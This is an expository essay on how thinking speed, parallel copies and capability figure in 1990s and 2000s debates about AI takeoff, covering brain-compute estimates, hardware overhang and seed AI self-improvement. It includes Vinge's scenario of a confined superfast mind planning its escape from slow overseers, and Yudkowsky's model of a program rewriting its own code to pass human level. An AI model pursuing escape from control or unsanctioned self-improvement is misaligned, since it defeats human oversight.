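# Speed and capability as separate measures of machine intelligence in debates about AI takeoff

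## Thinking speed, number of copies and capability

In debates about artificial intelligence, speed and capability are separate measures of machine intelligence. Speed is how much thinking a machine does in an hour, and capability is which problems it can solve at all. A machine might match a person at every intellectual task but take a month to do what the person does in a day. Another might run a thousand times faster than a person and never learn algebra. Transhumanists (people who want to use technology to push human abilities well past their present limits) argued about the difference on internet mailing lists in the 1990s. They wanted to know how quickly the world would change once a machine reached human level, and the answer seemed to depend on which measure was increasing.

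In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than any human at all intellectual activities could design an even better machine. That machine could do the same, and Good called the resulting runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". His argument did not establish how long each round of redesign would take. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's passage and added that the intervals between new generations of minds would probably get shorter.

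### Definitions

Serial speed is how fast one running system gets through a chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before it, as in a long proof. A machine with the same ability as a mathematician but ten times the serial speed would take 100 hours to finish a proof that takes the mathematician 1,000.

Parallel copies are several instances of a system working at the same time. Ten copies can mark a stack of exam papers in a tenth of the time one copy needs. Ten copies working on a proof can try ten different approaches, but none of them reaches line 40 any sooner than a single copy would.

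Capability, which writers in the 1990s mostly called "smartness" or "quality," is the set of problems a system can solve given ample time. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person but cannot draft a usable lease, however long it runs. "Human-level" refers only to capability. It means that a system can do the intellectual work a human can do, without specifying its speed or cost.

Subjective time is time counted by the amount of thinking done. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human lives through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, and a ten-minute phone call lasts it about a week. With *n* copies, each running at *s* times human speed for a calendar time *t*, the bookkeeping is short:

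- total thinking = *n* × *s* × *t*
- longest single chain of thought = *s* × *t*

One copy running at 1,000 times human speed and 1,000 copies running at human speed both produce 1,000 subjective years of thinking in a year, but only the fast copy can spend all of those years on one line of reasoning.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If the first human-level machine appeared in January and machines far beyond any human were running by March, takeoff would have lasted two months. It would have lasted about thirty years if those more capable machines had taken a generation to arrive.

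Crossing speed with capability gives four kinds of machine:

| | Slower than a human | Faster than a human |
|---|---|---|
| **Less able than a human** | A 1990s robot-vision program that needs an hour to find the parts in a cluttered bin | A pocket calculator, or an animal's mind run at high speed |
| **As able as a human** | A human-level program on a computer too weak for it, which gives sound answers weeks late | A human mind copied into a computer and run at 1,000 times its normal pace |

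The vision program is a real example from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Moravec, "bin-picking" programs took about an hour on machines that ran 10 million instructions a second (10 MIPS), and 10,000 MIPS would be enough for the job. A thousand times the computing power would cut the hour to under four seconds. This would move the program from the left column to the right without enabling it to do anything new.

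Real machines fit the table only loosely. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, matched the best human at chess but could do nothing else. The table also has no row for minds more capable than humans, such as Good's machine.

### The mailing lists

Most of the early argument took place on the Extropians email list. Max More and Tom Morrow had founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and its list became the main meeting place for people with futuristic interests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom posted there, and his *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) names Anders Sandberg (then a neuroscience student in Sweden), Alexander Chislenko, the programmer Hal Finney and the economist Robin Hanson among the more thoughtful regulars. Bostrom concedes that the quality of postings on such lists varied, "putting it mildly", but thinks the best were in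 some respects well ahead of anything in books or journals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and another regular, gave a similarly mixed account in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), which announced a smaller list. He praised the Extropians' intelligence but repeated three existing complaints about them: they talked too little about what to do now, nobody had the resources to do it, and too many posts were poor. When the Extropians spent two weeks of September 1998 discussing Vinge's idea of a singularity, Vinge joined in, and his messages appear in a selection of fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

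Part of this record is lost. In June 1999 a subscriber, Harvey Newstrom, pointed out that the list had once been for paying members only, who could not copy postings to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early days. In his reply, *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) put the loss at five years of posts and jokingly compared it, in capital letters, to the burning of the library of Alexandria. Without those posts, nobody can now check whether a list member made a given argument before Vinge or anyone else printed it.

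The SL4 mailing list succeeded the Extropians list and had a narrower scope. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked future technologies by how far they exceed what people already know about. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. One subscriber recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the main subject was machines with general intelligence, especially whether they would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky ran SL4 as a moderated list for advanced topics, which he called a "topic focus" list (Yudkowsky 2002), while the Extropians list allowed free speech. Some people posted to both, including Wei Dai, a computer engineer, who posted to Extropians from 1997 to 2003 and to SL4 from 2002 to 2008 (*Timeline of Wei Dai publications*).

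### Why the debaters tied speed to hardware

Run the same program on a computer twice as fast and it does the same thinking in half the time. If a mind is software, then its owners can buy speed, and in the 1990s the price of speed kept falling. Moore's law, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, is the regularity that computing power doubles about every eighteen months. (Moore originally counted components on a chip, and the doubling time has wandered between one year and two.)

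Suppose a program needs *R* operations a second to think at human pace, and the available hardware performs *H*. Then, roughly,

*n* × *s* = *H* / *R*

Hardware with 1,000 times the power required to run one copy at human speed can run one copy at 1,000 times human speed, 1,000 copies at human speed, or something in between. Anyone could look up the hardware's power, *H*, but the debaters had to estimate the required power, *R*, from the brain because nobody had the program.

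Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by starting with the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose function engineers already knew how to imitate. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the whole retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 operations a second. Moravec checked this estimate against Deep Blue, whose special chips did the work of a computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Kasparov and Deep Blue were nearly even, which fits the estimate if Kasparov's brain is about one-thirtieth efficient when it plays chess. This is weak support, since Moravec had no separate measurement of that efficiency and could only call the fraction plausible.

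Bostrom counted signals instead. The calculation in Bostrom (1998), *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, runs:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits a signal ≈ 10^17 operations a second

The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which Bostrom rounded down to 10^17. He treated this as close to an upper limit because it assumes that no signal is redundant, whereas large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to be distinguishable from noise. Moravec's figure is a thousand times lower because he assumed efficient code that imitates neurons a thousand at a time, without simulating each one.

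The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Reaching Moravec's figure from there would take about six doublings, and reaching Bostrom's ceiling about sixteen. Assuming a doubling every twelve to eighteen months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and his own ceiling between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines that powerful. Moravec was more interested in price. He thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to make one artificial human when real humans were plentiful and cheap to hire, so he estimated when computing power equal to a brain's would cost about $1,000, which he put in the 2020s.

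Under Moore's law, a thousandfold disagreement about the computing power needed for human-level intelligence shifts the date when computers are powerful enough by only ten doublings, or ten to fifteen years. The disagreement matters far more for speed. If Bostrom's upper estimate is the true requirement, a human-level program found when computers performing 10^17 operations a second are common would think at human speed on one of them. It would get through almost three subjective years a day if Moravec is right.

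Later evidence did not close the gap between the estimates. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, had passed Moravec's estimate. He also calculated that the Blue Brain project, a Swiss attempt to simulate brain tissue in fine biological detail, would need about 2 × 10^19 operations a second to simulate a whole brain in real time, two hundred times his earlier upper estimate. A program that only has to think as well as a brain, without closely copying its cells, might need much less.

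Blue Gene got its power from many processors working in parallel, none of them especially fast. Bostrom anticipated this in 2000 and proposed reading Moore's law as a statement about how much computing a given sum of money buys, since that could diverge from the speed of a single processor. For a program built like a brain, the lack of faster processors is a limited problem at first. Neurons are slow (about 100 signals a second) and billions of them work at once, so many processors of moderate speed can share the job of simulating one brain. Once the work cannot be divided any further, extra processors can run more copies of the program but cannot make each copy faster.

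Speed and copies also differ in how much memory they need. Moravec estimated that the brain stores about 10^14 bytes, one for each synapse. A faster mind can use the same memory, but a second copy needs more room for whatever it learns on its own. Moravec noticed a similar trade-off in ordinary computers. Those with little memory for their processing power seem fast but can hold only small programs, while those with a lot of memory can hold bigger programs but run them unpleasantly slowly. Copies don't have to be trained separately, so a robot maker can train one system for years and ship the result to every customer. Bostrom likewise expected that once one AI had mastered a field, later ones could load its program and start from there.

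Bostrom could therefore make a prediction that required no progress in software. If a human-level AI's program stayed the same, the AI would run twice as fast after eighteen months because the hardware would be twice as fast. After fifteen years it would think about a thousand times faster than at the start, but it would not be able to solve any new kinds of problems. Bostrom said this result was what others had called "weak superintelligence". The prediction depends on Moore's law holding, which Bostrom would not trust more than about fifteen years ahead.

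### Weak, strong, collective

Vinge introduced the term "weak superhumanity" in 1993 for the fast-thinking form of superhuman intelligence. He was disagreeing with Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, who thought people could confine a superhuman machine and still use its answers safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time, so the prisoner could spend ten years on an escape plan in little more than five minutes. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, which it would experience as tens of thousands of years.

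"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. Vinge found it hard to say what else it would involve, but used the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed to suggest that speed alone might never produce it. He thought too many writers on superintelligence considered only the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

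Vinge's own essay mixes speed and capability. To show how large the coming change would be, he compared humans with natural selection, which solves problems thousands of times more slowly because it works only through trials in the real world, while humans can imagine them. Imagining a trial is a new ability, but Vinge describes the benefit as a gain in speed. Someone who sees only that solutions are arriving sooner cannot tell whether speed or capability has improved.

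In *(Ir)Relevance of Transhumanity in a Strong AI Future*, Charlie Stross (1998), now known as a science-fiction novelist, drew the distinction more clearly for the Extropians. A weakly superhuman AI may fit a month of thinking into a few minutes (a speed-up of nearly 9,000 if "a few" means five), but it thinks no better than a human with the same information and subjective time. This implies a test. If the machine's advantage disappears when a human has equal information and subjective time, the machine was only faster. Stross also described how weakly superhuman AI might lead to the strong kind. If human-equivalent minds can create a qualitatively better mind at all, a fast one will probably do it, and sooner than onlookers expect. Nobody on the list could show that human-equivalent minds can do this.

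The terms took their lasting form that summer. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce had founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, and Bostrom was drafting its list of frequently asked questions, on which more than fifty people commented. The draft entry on superintelligence, posted to the Extropians as Bostrom (1998), *FAQ: superintelligence*, renamed Vinge's pair weak and strong superintelligence. Its example of weak superintelligence is an upload, a human mind transferred to a computer, that runs a thousand times as fast as a biological brain and perceives the world as slowed down by the same factor. Strong superintelligence is both faster than a human brain and better in quality. Bostrom wrote only that some people believed in minds that no human brain could match, however fast it ran, and he warned that the line between weak and strong might not be clear-cut.

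Neither pair of terms covered the number of minds working together. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom had denied that a company or the scientific community could count as a superintelligence, since they are not intellects and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with them. He later changed his mind, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms where the FAQ had two. Speed superintelligence, the old weak kind, does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. Quality superintelligence, the old strong kind, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Collective superintelligence, the new form, is a large number of lesser minds organised so that together they far outperform any existing thinker or institution across many general fields. A thousand copies of one able program could qualify if they worked together well enough.

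None of these vocabularies has a name for a machine that is as able as a human but slower. Vinge mentioned such a machine in brackets in 1993 and called the possibility farfetched.

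## The human-level machine that runs slowly

Vinge expected critics of machine intelligence to get a good press for some years yet, because he thought it was probably foolish to expect a human equivalent until computers were as powerful as a brain. He allowed that someone might build a human equivalent on weaker hardware by accepting a being that was "literally slow". He called this far-fetched because writing the software would probably take many false starts and experiments. He therefore expected self-aware machines only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain.

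How slowly a human-level program would have run in 1993 depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power one uses. Vinge described an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. If the gap were 1,000, the program would need about 17 minutes to do one second's worth of thinking. Others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believe, which could leave the computers short by a factor of 10^10. The same second of thought would then take more than 300 years.

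AI researchers had disagreed about this since the early 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the roboticist Hans Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, considered existing computers sufficient for human-level AI and thought only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec, who was working on computer vision, found the machines hopelessly slow. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he judged them 100,000 to a million times too slow to match human nerve tissue. He also thought they needed far more memory. If they had lacked only speed, both men could have been right, because the right program could have reached human-level intelligence on those computers while running very slowly.

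### Four messages in April 2000

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter chaired a public symposium at Stanford University called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The announcement, which Engelbart (2000) forwarded in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, asked whether thinking would one day happen millions of times faster than in brains. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level machines fairly soon. John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, doubted that anyone would get far without a much better theory of intelligence.

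Mike Linksvayer attended the Hofstadter symposium and wrote to the Extropians about it on 4 April. According to Linksvayer (2000), *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, someone asked Kurzweil and Moravec whether a computer from 2000 could run an intelligent program that people knew how to write a century later. Both seemed to say that computers in 2000 had too little storage and processing power. Linksvayer understood the point about storage, but he asked of an intelligent program on very slow hardware, "why can't it just be really slow?"

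Linksvayer's question assumes that the program exists. Vinge had doubted that anyone could write it on weak hardware, and he could be right about that even if Linksvayer is right that it would run.

Billy Brown, another subscriber, answered that afternoon. He wrote that the machine could in theory be slow if it had the storage, but he thought a human-level AI that ran a million times slower than a person would be useless. He did not explain the figure of a million, but later in the message he estimated that a human-equivalent system would need 10^15 operations a second to run in real time. A millionth of that is 10^9, about what a fast desktop computer could do in 2000.

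Yudkowsky replied within half an hour that it would do "a great deal of good", and listed the ways:

- It could rewrite its own source code, however slowly.
- Fast automatic routines could do most of its work, with brief stretches of conscious thought to help them.
- It would run much faster on next year's hardware, or it could persuade IBM or some other funder to buy a lot more of this year's.
- Its makers would know that they had solved the problem of intelligence.
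- They could put a "Sysop seed" on a CD and ask Eric Drexler to run it on the first nanocomputer. (A Sysop was Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence that would watch over and protect humanity. He wanted to shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of nanotechnology and the arrival of such a guardian.)

Brown replied the same evening that he would have agreed if the machine were only ten or a hundred times too slow. But if it were a million times too slow, a ten-minute conversation would take almost 20 years, and finding out whether the machine was really human-equivalent would take decades. He said even a research tool would stop being useful somewhere between 100 and 1,000 times too slow. He thought anyone with a slower machine would do better to ignore it, work on something more tractable and wait for faster hardware.

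Brown's arithmetic is right. Ten minutes times a million is ten million minutes, and a year has about 526,000 minutes, which gives 19 years. The same calculation for smaller slowdowns shows why he drew the line where he did:

| Slowdown | Time for ten minutes of thinking | Thinking done in one calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 hours | 3.7 days |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 9 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 19 years | 32 seconds |

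If the machine runs 1,000 times slower than a human, it does about one working day of thinking a year. A research group could ask it a question and get a considered answer within weeks.

If the machine runs a million times slower than a human, several of Yudkowsky's uses for it fail. A machine with 32 seconds of thought a year cannot rewrite much code, and its makers could hardly demonstrate it to IBM. The remaining uses require only having the program. Next year's computer will run it faster whether or not anyone runs it this year, and Drexler could run his copy on a far better computer. Its makers might also know that they had solved intelligence, but only if they understood why the program worked, since they could not confirm it by talking to the machine.

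The CD holds about 7 × 10^8 bytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory, so Yudkowsky must have meant a compact starting program that would learn the rest. Humans begin in a similar way. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) puts the human genome at a few billion bits, roughly a CD's worth. But on slow hardware, a starting program would learn slowly.

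Brown's own numbers also weaken his case. The millionfold gap applies to a desktop computer. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, so a program needing 10^15 would have run on it about 670 times too slowly, which is within Brown's limit. He also mentioned a machine being built for about $100 million and meant to reach 10^15. This was probably IBM's Blue Gene, which had reached about a quarter of that speed by October 2005. If somebody had found the program in 2000, persuading a rich funder would have been the most practical item on Yudkowsky's list, provided its discoverers could show in some other way that it worked.

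Part of the disagreement was over what a human-level machine is for. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, later separated two meanings of "human-level". The first is a machine that can do what a human does, regardless of cost or speed. The second is a machine that can replace a human because it is as cheap and works in the same situations. The first meaning matters for how people would react to news of such a machine, which was close to Yudkowsky's concern. Brown was asking for something closer to the second, a machine that can replace workers or speed up research. AI Impacts found it hard to say how long after the first kind of machine the second would arrive, partly because an early machine might be much slower than a human as well as more expensive.

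### How long faster hardware takes to close the gap

Suppose a program runs *G* times slower than a person, and hardware doubles in speed every 18 months. The machine reaches human speed after

1.5 × log₂ *G* years

Closing a 100-fold speed gap takes 6.6 doublings, or 10 years. A 1,000-fold gap takes 10 doublings, or 15 years, and a million-fold gap takes 20 doublings, or 30 years. Each extra factor of ten adds only five years. On this schedule, the machine Brown dismissed as useless in 2000 would think at human speed by 2030, even if nobody improved the program and the machine did nothing to speed up hardware research.

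Brown's figure of almost 20 years for a conversation also assumes that the machine stays on the computer it started on. If its owners keep moving it to the latest hardware, the ten minutes of thinking take about five years. If they wait three years before starting it, it finishes only seven months later. Yudkowsky was therefore right that next year's hardware makes a large difference, though almost nothing is lost by waiting for it, as Brown said.

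A similar calculation shows that a continually upgraded machine, however slowly it starts, will have done only about 2.2 years of thinking by the time it reaches human speed, half of it in the last 18 months. A program that needed 20 years of experience to become a competent adult would get there about five years after the hardware reached human speed. Starting the program decades before that point, rather than at it, would bring adulthood forward by less than three months, because by then the machine would be running about ten times faster than a person and could do the extra 2.2 years of thinking in that time.

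Bostrom's 1998 prediction that hardware upgrades alone would turn a human-level AI into a weak superintelligence applies the same reasoning to speeds above human. He didn't discuss machines that start out slower than people, but the argument works from any starting speed. The same program can be Linksvayer's slow machine on one computer and Bostrom's weak superintelligence on another built decades later. A machine that starts 1,000 times slower than a person reaches human speed after 15 years and runs 1,000 times faster than a person after 30. Going from ten times slower to ten times faster takes ten years.

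This schedule could slip in several ways. Bostrom would not rely on Moore's law for more than about fifteen years, which is long enough to close a thousandfold gap, but a millionfold gap would take twice as long. Moore's law also describes how much computing power a given sum buys, so progress depends on budgets too. Moravec recalls that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second for some 35 years, until around 1990. Prices fell throughout that period, but research budgets fell too, so researchers got cheaper machines rather than faster ones.

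The size of the gap is uncertain. Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain rose from 10^12 operations a second in 1974 to 10^13 in the mid-1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. If computing power doubles every 18 months, each tenfold increase in the estimate cancels five years of hardware progress.

Hardware might also stop improving before it can run a human-level machine at human speed. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 scenarios for whole brain emulation, the scanning of a brain in detail and running of the copy on a computer. In his model, computing power can eventually level off, and in about 20% of the scenarios hardware never becomes good enough for a project with at most a billion dollars to spend on computing to run an emulation in real time. Sandberg notes that a slower emulation needs proportionally less computing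 power, so a project that accepted one could succeed earlier, but he left this out of the model. In some of the scenarios where hardware stalls, a slow emulation might be the only kind anyone could ever run.

### A fast machine that is less able

A machine that is fast but less able than a human gains just as much speed from each doubling. If its program stays the same, it gives the same answers sooner.

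A recent chip made a language model much faster without making it more capable. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, tried out a system from the Canadian startup Taalas that builds Llama 3.1 8B, a model released in July 2024, directly into the hardware. At 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, it writes a novel's worth of text in about six seconds. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, this is almost ten times as fast as earlier hardware. But the model was already 19 months old when the chip came out, and upgrading it means making another chip, which Willison expects to take a long time.

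In the Extropians' April 2000 thread, Robert Bradbury argued on 5 April that the brain is general-purpose hardware, and that once engineers understand exactly what some part of it does, they can put that function on a cheap, fast chip. He expected this to happen with speech recognition within a few years. His approach could speed up a slow human-level machine, but only in the functions that somebody already understands well enough to build into a chip.

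Faster hardware closes the gap in ability only if more computing power also leads to better programs. Moravec thought it usually did, and argued in his 1998 paper on computer hardware that AI performance tends to improve at the pace that researchers get faster computers. He later recalled that when roboticists' computers went from 1 to 100 million instructions a second in the 1990s, robots began to drive long distances at speed, which had seemed impossible before.

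Some of that gain came from speed alone. A vision program that takes an hour to find the edge of the road cannot steer a car, so on tasks with a deadline a faster machine looks like a more able one. The rest came from people, who used the extra power to try out more ideas and write larger programs. At Stanford, Kurzweil said that something like Moore's law applies to software too. When Holland asked why, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. Without such a law, 30 years of faster hardware can make the slow human-level machine very fast but does not make the less able machine more capable.

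### Why memory is a threshold

Linksvayer and Brown both made an exception for storage, with good reason. A slow reader can finish a long novel, but one who forgets everything more than ten pages back cannot follow the plot at any speed.

Alan Turing had set out the principle half a century earlier in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He explained that one digital computer can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, so that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody has to design a new machine for each new job. The imitating computer must have enough storage, however, because with *S* bits it can be in at most 2^*S* states. The Manchester computer of Turing's day had about 165,000 bits. If a program has to distinguish more situations than the computer has states, the computer will treat some of them as the same, and running it for longer does not add any states.

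In practice engineers can soften the threshold by adding slower storage. A program too big for a computer's main memory can sit on a disk, and the processor fetches each piece as it needs it. The shortage of fast memory then turns into a loss of speed. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes something close to the test that the Stanford audience had imagined, with software from the future on a computer of about 2000. The company bought an old Pentium II machine with 128 megabytes of memory for £118.88 and loaded modern language models onto it:

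| Model size (parameters) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 260,000 | 39 |
| 15 million | 1.03 |
| 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimate) |

The largest model does not fit in memory, so EXO Labs estimated its speed from a part that does fit and the time needed to read the rest from disk. At one token every 108 seconds, a 100-word answer would take about four hours. Even the billion-parameter model is small and far from human-level, but the figures support Linksvayer's point that an old computer can run the program very slowly if there is somewhere to store it.

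A computer can also use less storage by taking more time, if it can generate the missing information from a rule. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on only 27 processors. The computers regenerated the connections between neurons whenever the simulation needed them, so he did not have to store them. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days, a slowdown of about four million times. But what a person has learned in a lifetime does not follow from a short rule, so a computer running a copy of that person's mind would have to store it.

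Computers that are far too slow usually have far too little memory as well. Moravec observed that memory and speed had grown together throughout the history of computing, at about one byte for each instruction per second. He divided memory by speed to get a "time constant", roughly how long a computer takes to run through its memory once. The processors in the early Macintoshes, for example, all ran at half a million instructions a second. The 1984 original had an eighth of a megabyte of memory, which gave it a time constant of a quarter of a second, and people considered it very fast. The last of them had four megabytes and a time constant of eight seconds, and was intolerably slow with the bigger programs it could hold.

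Moravec's estimates of the brain's memory and speed give it a time constant of one second, which is the time it would take to run through its memory once. A machine with the same memory and a millionth of the speed would take more than eleven days. Nobody sells a computer with that much memory and so little speed. The Pentium II that EXO Labs bought, for example, had roughly a millionth of both the brain's memory and its speed.

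Estimates differ on whether ordinary computers would pass through a stage of having enough memory to match the brain but too little speed. On Moravec's figures, they reach the brain's memory and speed together, so there is no such stage. Bostrom assumed about a byte for each synapse, or 5 × 10^14 bytes in all, but up to 10^17 operations a second. At that upper figure, a computer with one byte of memory for each operation per second would have enough memory while it was still 200 times too slow. If speed doubled every 18 months, the stage would last about eleven years. Bostrom concluded that speed was the measure to watch, and Sandberg likewise expects storage for a brain emulation to be available many years before the processing power. If they are right, there would be about a decade in which engineers who had the program could build a slow human-level machine with standard equipment.

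### Testing a mind that takes weeks to answer

Slow hardware does the most harm while the program is being developed. Programmers find mistakes by running a program, seeing where it goes wrong, changing something and running it again. Suppose a fault appears only after the machine has done what would be an hour of thinking at human speed. Each test then takes four days at a slowdown of 100, six weeks at 1,000 and 114 years at a million. A hundred such tests, a modest number for a large program, would take eleven years at a slowdown of 1,000. By then the hardware would have improved so much that most of the early tests would have been a waste of time.

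Slowness also makes it hard to tell whether a machine is thinking or stuck. If a machine runs a million times slower than a person, six months without output is equivalent to a pause of about 16 seconds, which a person might easily take over a hard question.

Programmers can partly remedy this by saving the contents of memory just before a fault and restarting from there, running several copies with a different correction in each, or testing the parts separately. For brain emulation, Sandberg points out that if computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and will know that the method works. None of this reveals faults that appear only when the complete human-level system has been running for a long time.

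Brown had a version of this problem in mind when he discussed John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, who also spoke at Stanford. Genetic programming generates many candidate programs, keeps the best and recombines them. Linksvayer recalled that Koza had needed about 10^15 operations to evolve a program that imitated perhaps one second of brain activity, and that Koza took this as a sign of how hard machine intelligence would be. Linksvayer was unconvinced because anyone can copy a program once it has evolved, so the computation needed to find it then hardly matters.

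Brown answered that someone has to do that work the first time. He thought that evolving a human-equivalent program would mean running hundreds or thousands of candidates at once, probably for years, on a computer capable of 10^17 to 10^19 operations a second, or 100 to 10,000 times the power he thought necessary to run the finished program at human speed. Researchers who had to find the program this way would already have hardware that could run it faster than human speed, so the first human-level machine would never go through a slow stage.

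## Whether hardware or software arrives last

Brown's point about genetic programming is one case of a general rule. A human-level machine needs a program and a computer that can run it, and whichever arrives last determines what the first such machine is like. If people have the program and are waiting for faster computers, the first machine will be slow. If they have fast computers and are waiting for the program, the first machine can work faster than a human from its first day, or run in many copies.

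### The same program, thirty years apart

Suppose a human-level program needs 10^14 operations a second to think at human pace, which was Moravec's estimate, and somebody finds it when the best available computer performs only 10^11. The computer can run only one copy, at a thousandth of human speed. If the owners keep moving the program to better hardware, and speeds double every 18 months, it will have done about a week of thinking after five years and less than three months after ten. It will reach human speed in year 15. Anyone who hears about the program at the start has more than a decade to prepare.

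Now suppose that nobody finds the program until thirty years later, when computers perform 10^17 operations a second, a thousand times what the program needs to run at human speed. A single copy running 1,000 times faster than a person would do more thinking on its first day than the early machine would have done in its first fifteen years. The owners could instead run up to 1,000 copies at human speed.

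| | Thousandfold shortage | Thousandfold surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10^11 | 10^17 |
| Thinking done on the first day | 86 seconds | 2.7 years |
| Time needed to do one year of thinking | 13 years | 9 hours |

The surplus is usually called a "hardware overhang". AI Impacts defines this as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software. If that hardware does not yet exist, the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare for a while. Usage of the term varies. *Taboo compute overhang*, a LessWrong post, recommends avoiding it or defining it every time, and suggests that the best definition would be about how quickly developers could scale up their largest training runs. A surplus also matters only if the program's owners can get access to it. Computers already running payrolls and weather forecasts do not help until somebody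 buys or rents them.

### Vinge's reason for expecting software last

Vinge thought that writing the program would involve many false starts and experiments, and that computers would keep improving in the meantime. He didn't say how long this would take, but if it took until fifteen years after computers matched the brain, the programmers would have computers a thousand times as powerful as the brain.

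A hardware surplus makes a surprise more likely. Vinge wrote that the decisive event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. He imagined one of them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. If the hardware were a thousand times more powerful than the program needed, such an adjustment could turn a useless program into a very fast mind within an afternoon.

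The software might also never arrive. In the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Vinge ranked the outcomes he could foresee. He thought the most likely was a very "hard" (sudden) takeoff, as opposed to a "soft" (gradual) one. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people would never get beyond current software engineering and would fail to manage the complexity. Putting these two outcomes at the top is natural for someone who thinks software is the main obstacle, because either nobody gets past it or somebody does when the hardware is already far ahead.

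### Yudkowsky's model of self-improvement

Max More, co-founder of the Extropy Institute, had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, and he accepted that speeding it up would probably produce weak superhumanity. But he doubted that this would lead immediately to minds drastically more intelligent than humans. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not managed to make anyone much smarter. He thought faster thinking would make little difference without better ideas about intelligence, since a community of human researchers can also get through a lot of thinking by dividing up the work.

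Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. He answered it with a model of a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own code. The model has three quantities:

- Power is the raw computing power available to the program.
- Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power.
- Intelligence is the result of power and efficiency together, and it includes skill at programming.

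A program skilled at programming can make its own code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent and able to improve its code further. Its computing power stays roughly constant in the short run and rises only over months, as hardware improves, until the program is intelligent enough to help design better hardware.

Yudkowsky described the loop without numbers, but an example shows how it can behave. Suppose a program gains 10 points of intelligence, uses them to improve its code, and gains another 5 points, then 2.5, and so on. The gains add up to 20 points and the program stalls. If each gain is instead 10% larger than the last, 10 points lead to 11, then 12.1, and the program keeps improving until the returns fall. Yudkowsky called the stall a "bottleneck", and he called the point where the gains become self-sustaining the "Transcend Point".

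A stalled program can sometimes trade speed for capability. If it searches ten times as widely for improvements, it gets the effect of ten times the power but runs ten times more slowly. Yudkowsky thought this might get a program past some bottlenecks, but perhaps not one caused by its architecture, or overall design. His example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb to improve its own rules of thumb. EURISKO could not write new abilities for itself, and Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to get stuck at the same point. He predicted "a bottleneck followed by a sharp snap upwards", with the snap coming once the AI understood its own architecture and taking it from below human level to well past it.

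Yudkowsky also considered an argument for More's side that More had not used. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that minds in general get stuck at about that level. Yudkowsky disagreed because human brains do not redesign themselves. Evolution shaped the genes that determine how the brain wires itself, so a program that rewrites itself need not stop at the human level. He added that a program with every human ability would be better than a human, since it could combine those abilities with a computer's fast routines. He imagined a Kasparov who could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square and have the computer examine a million moves in a fraction of a second.

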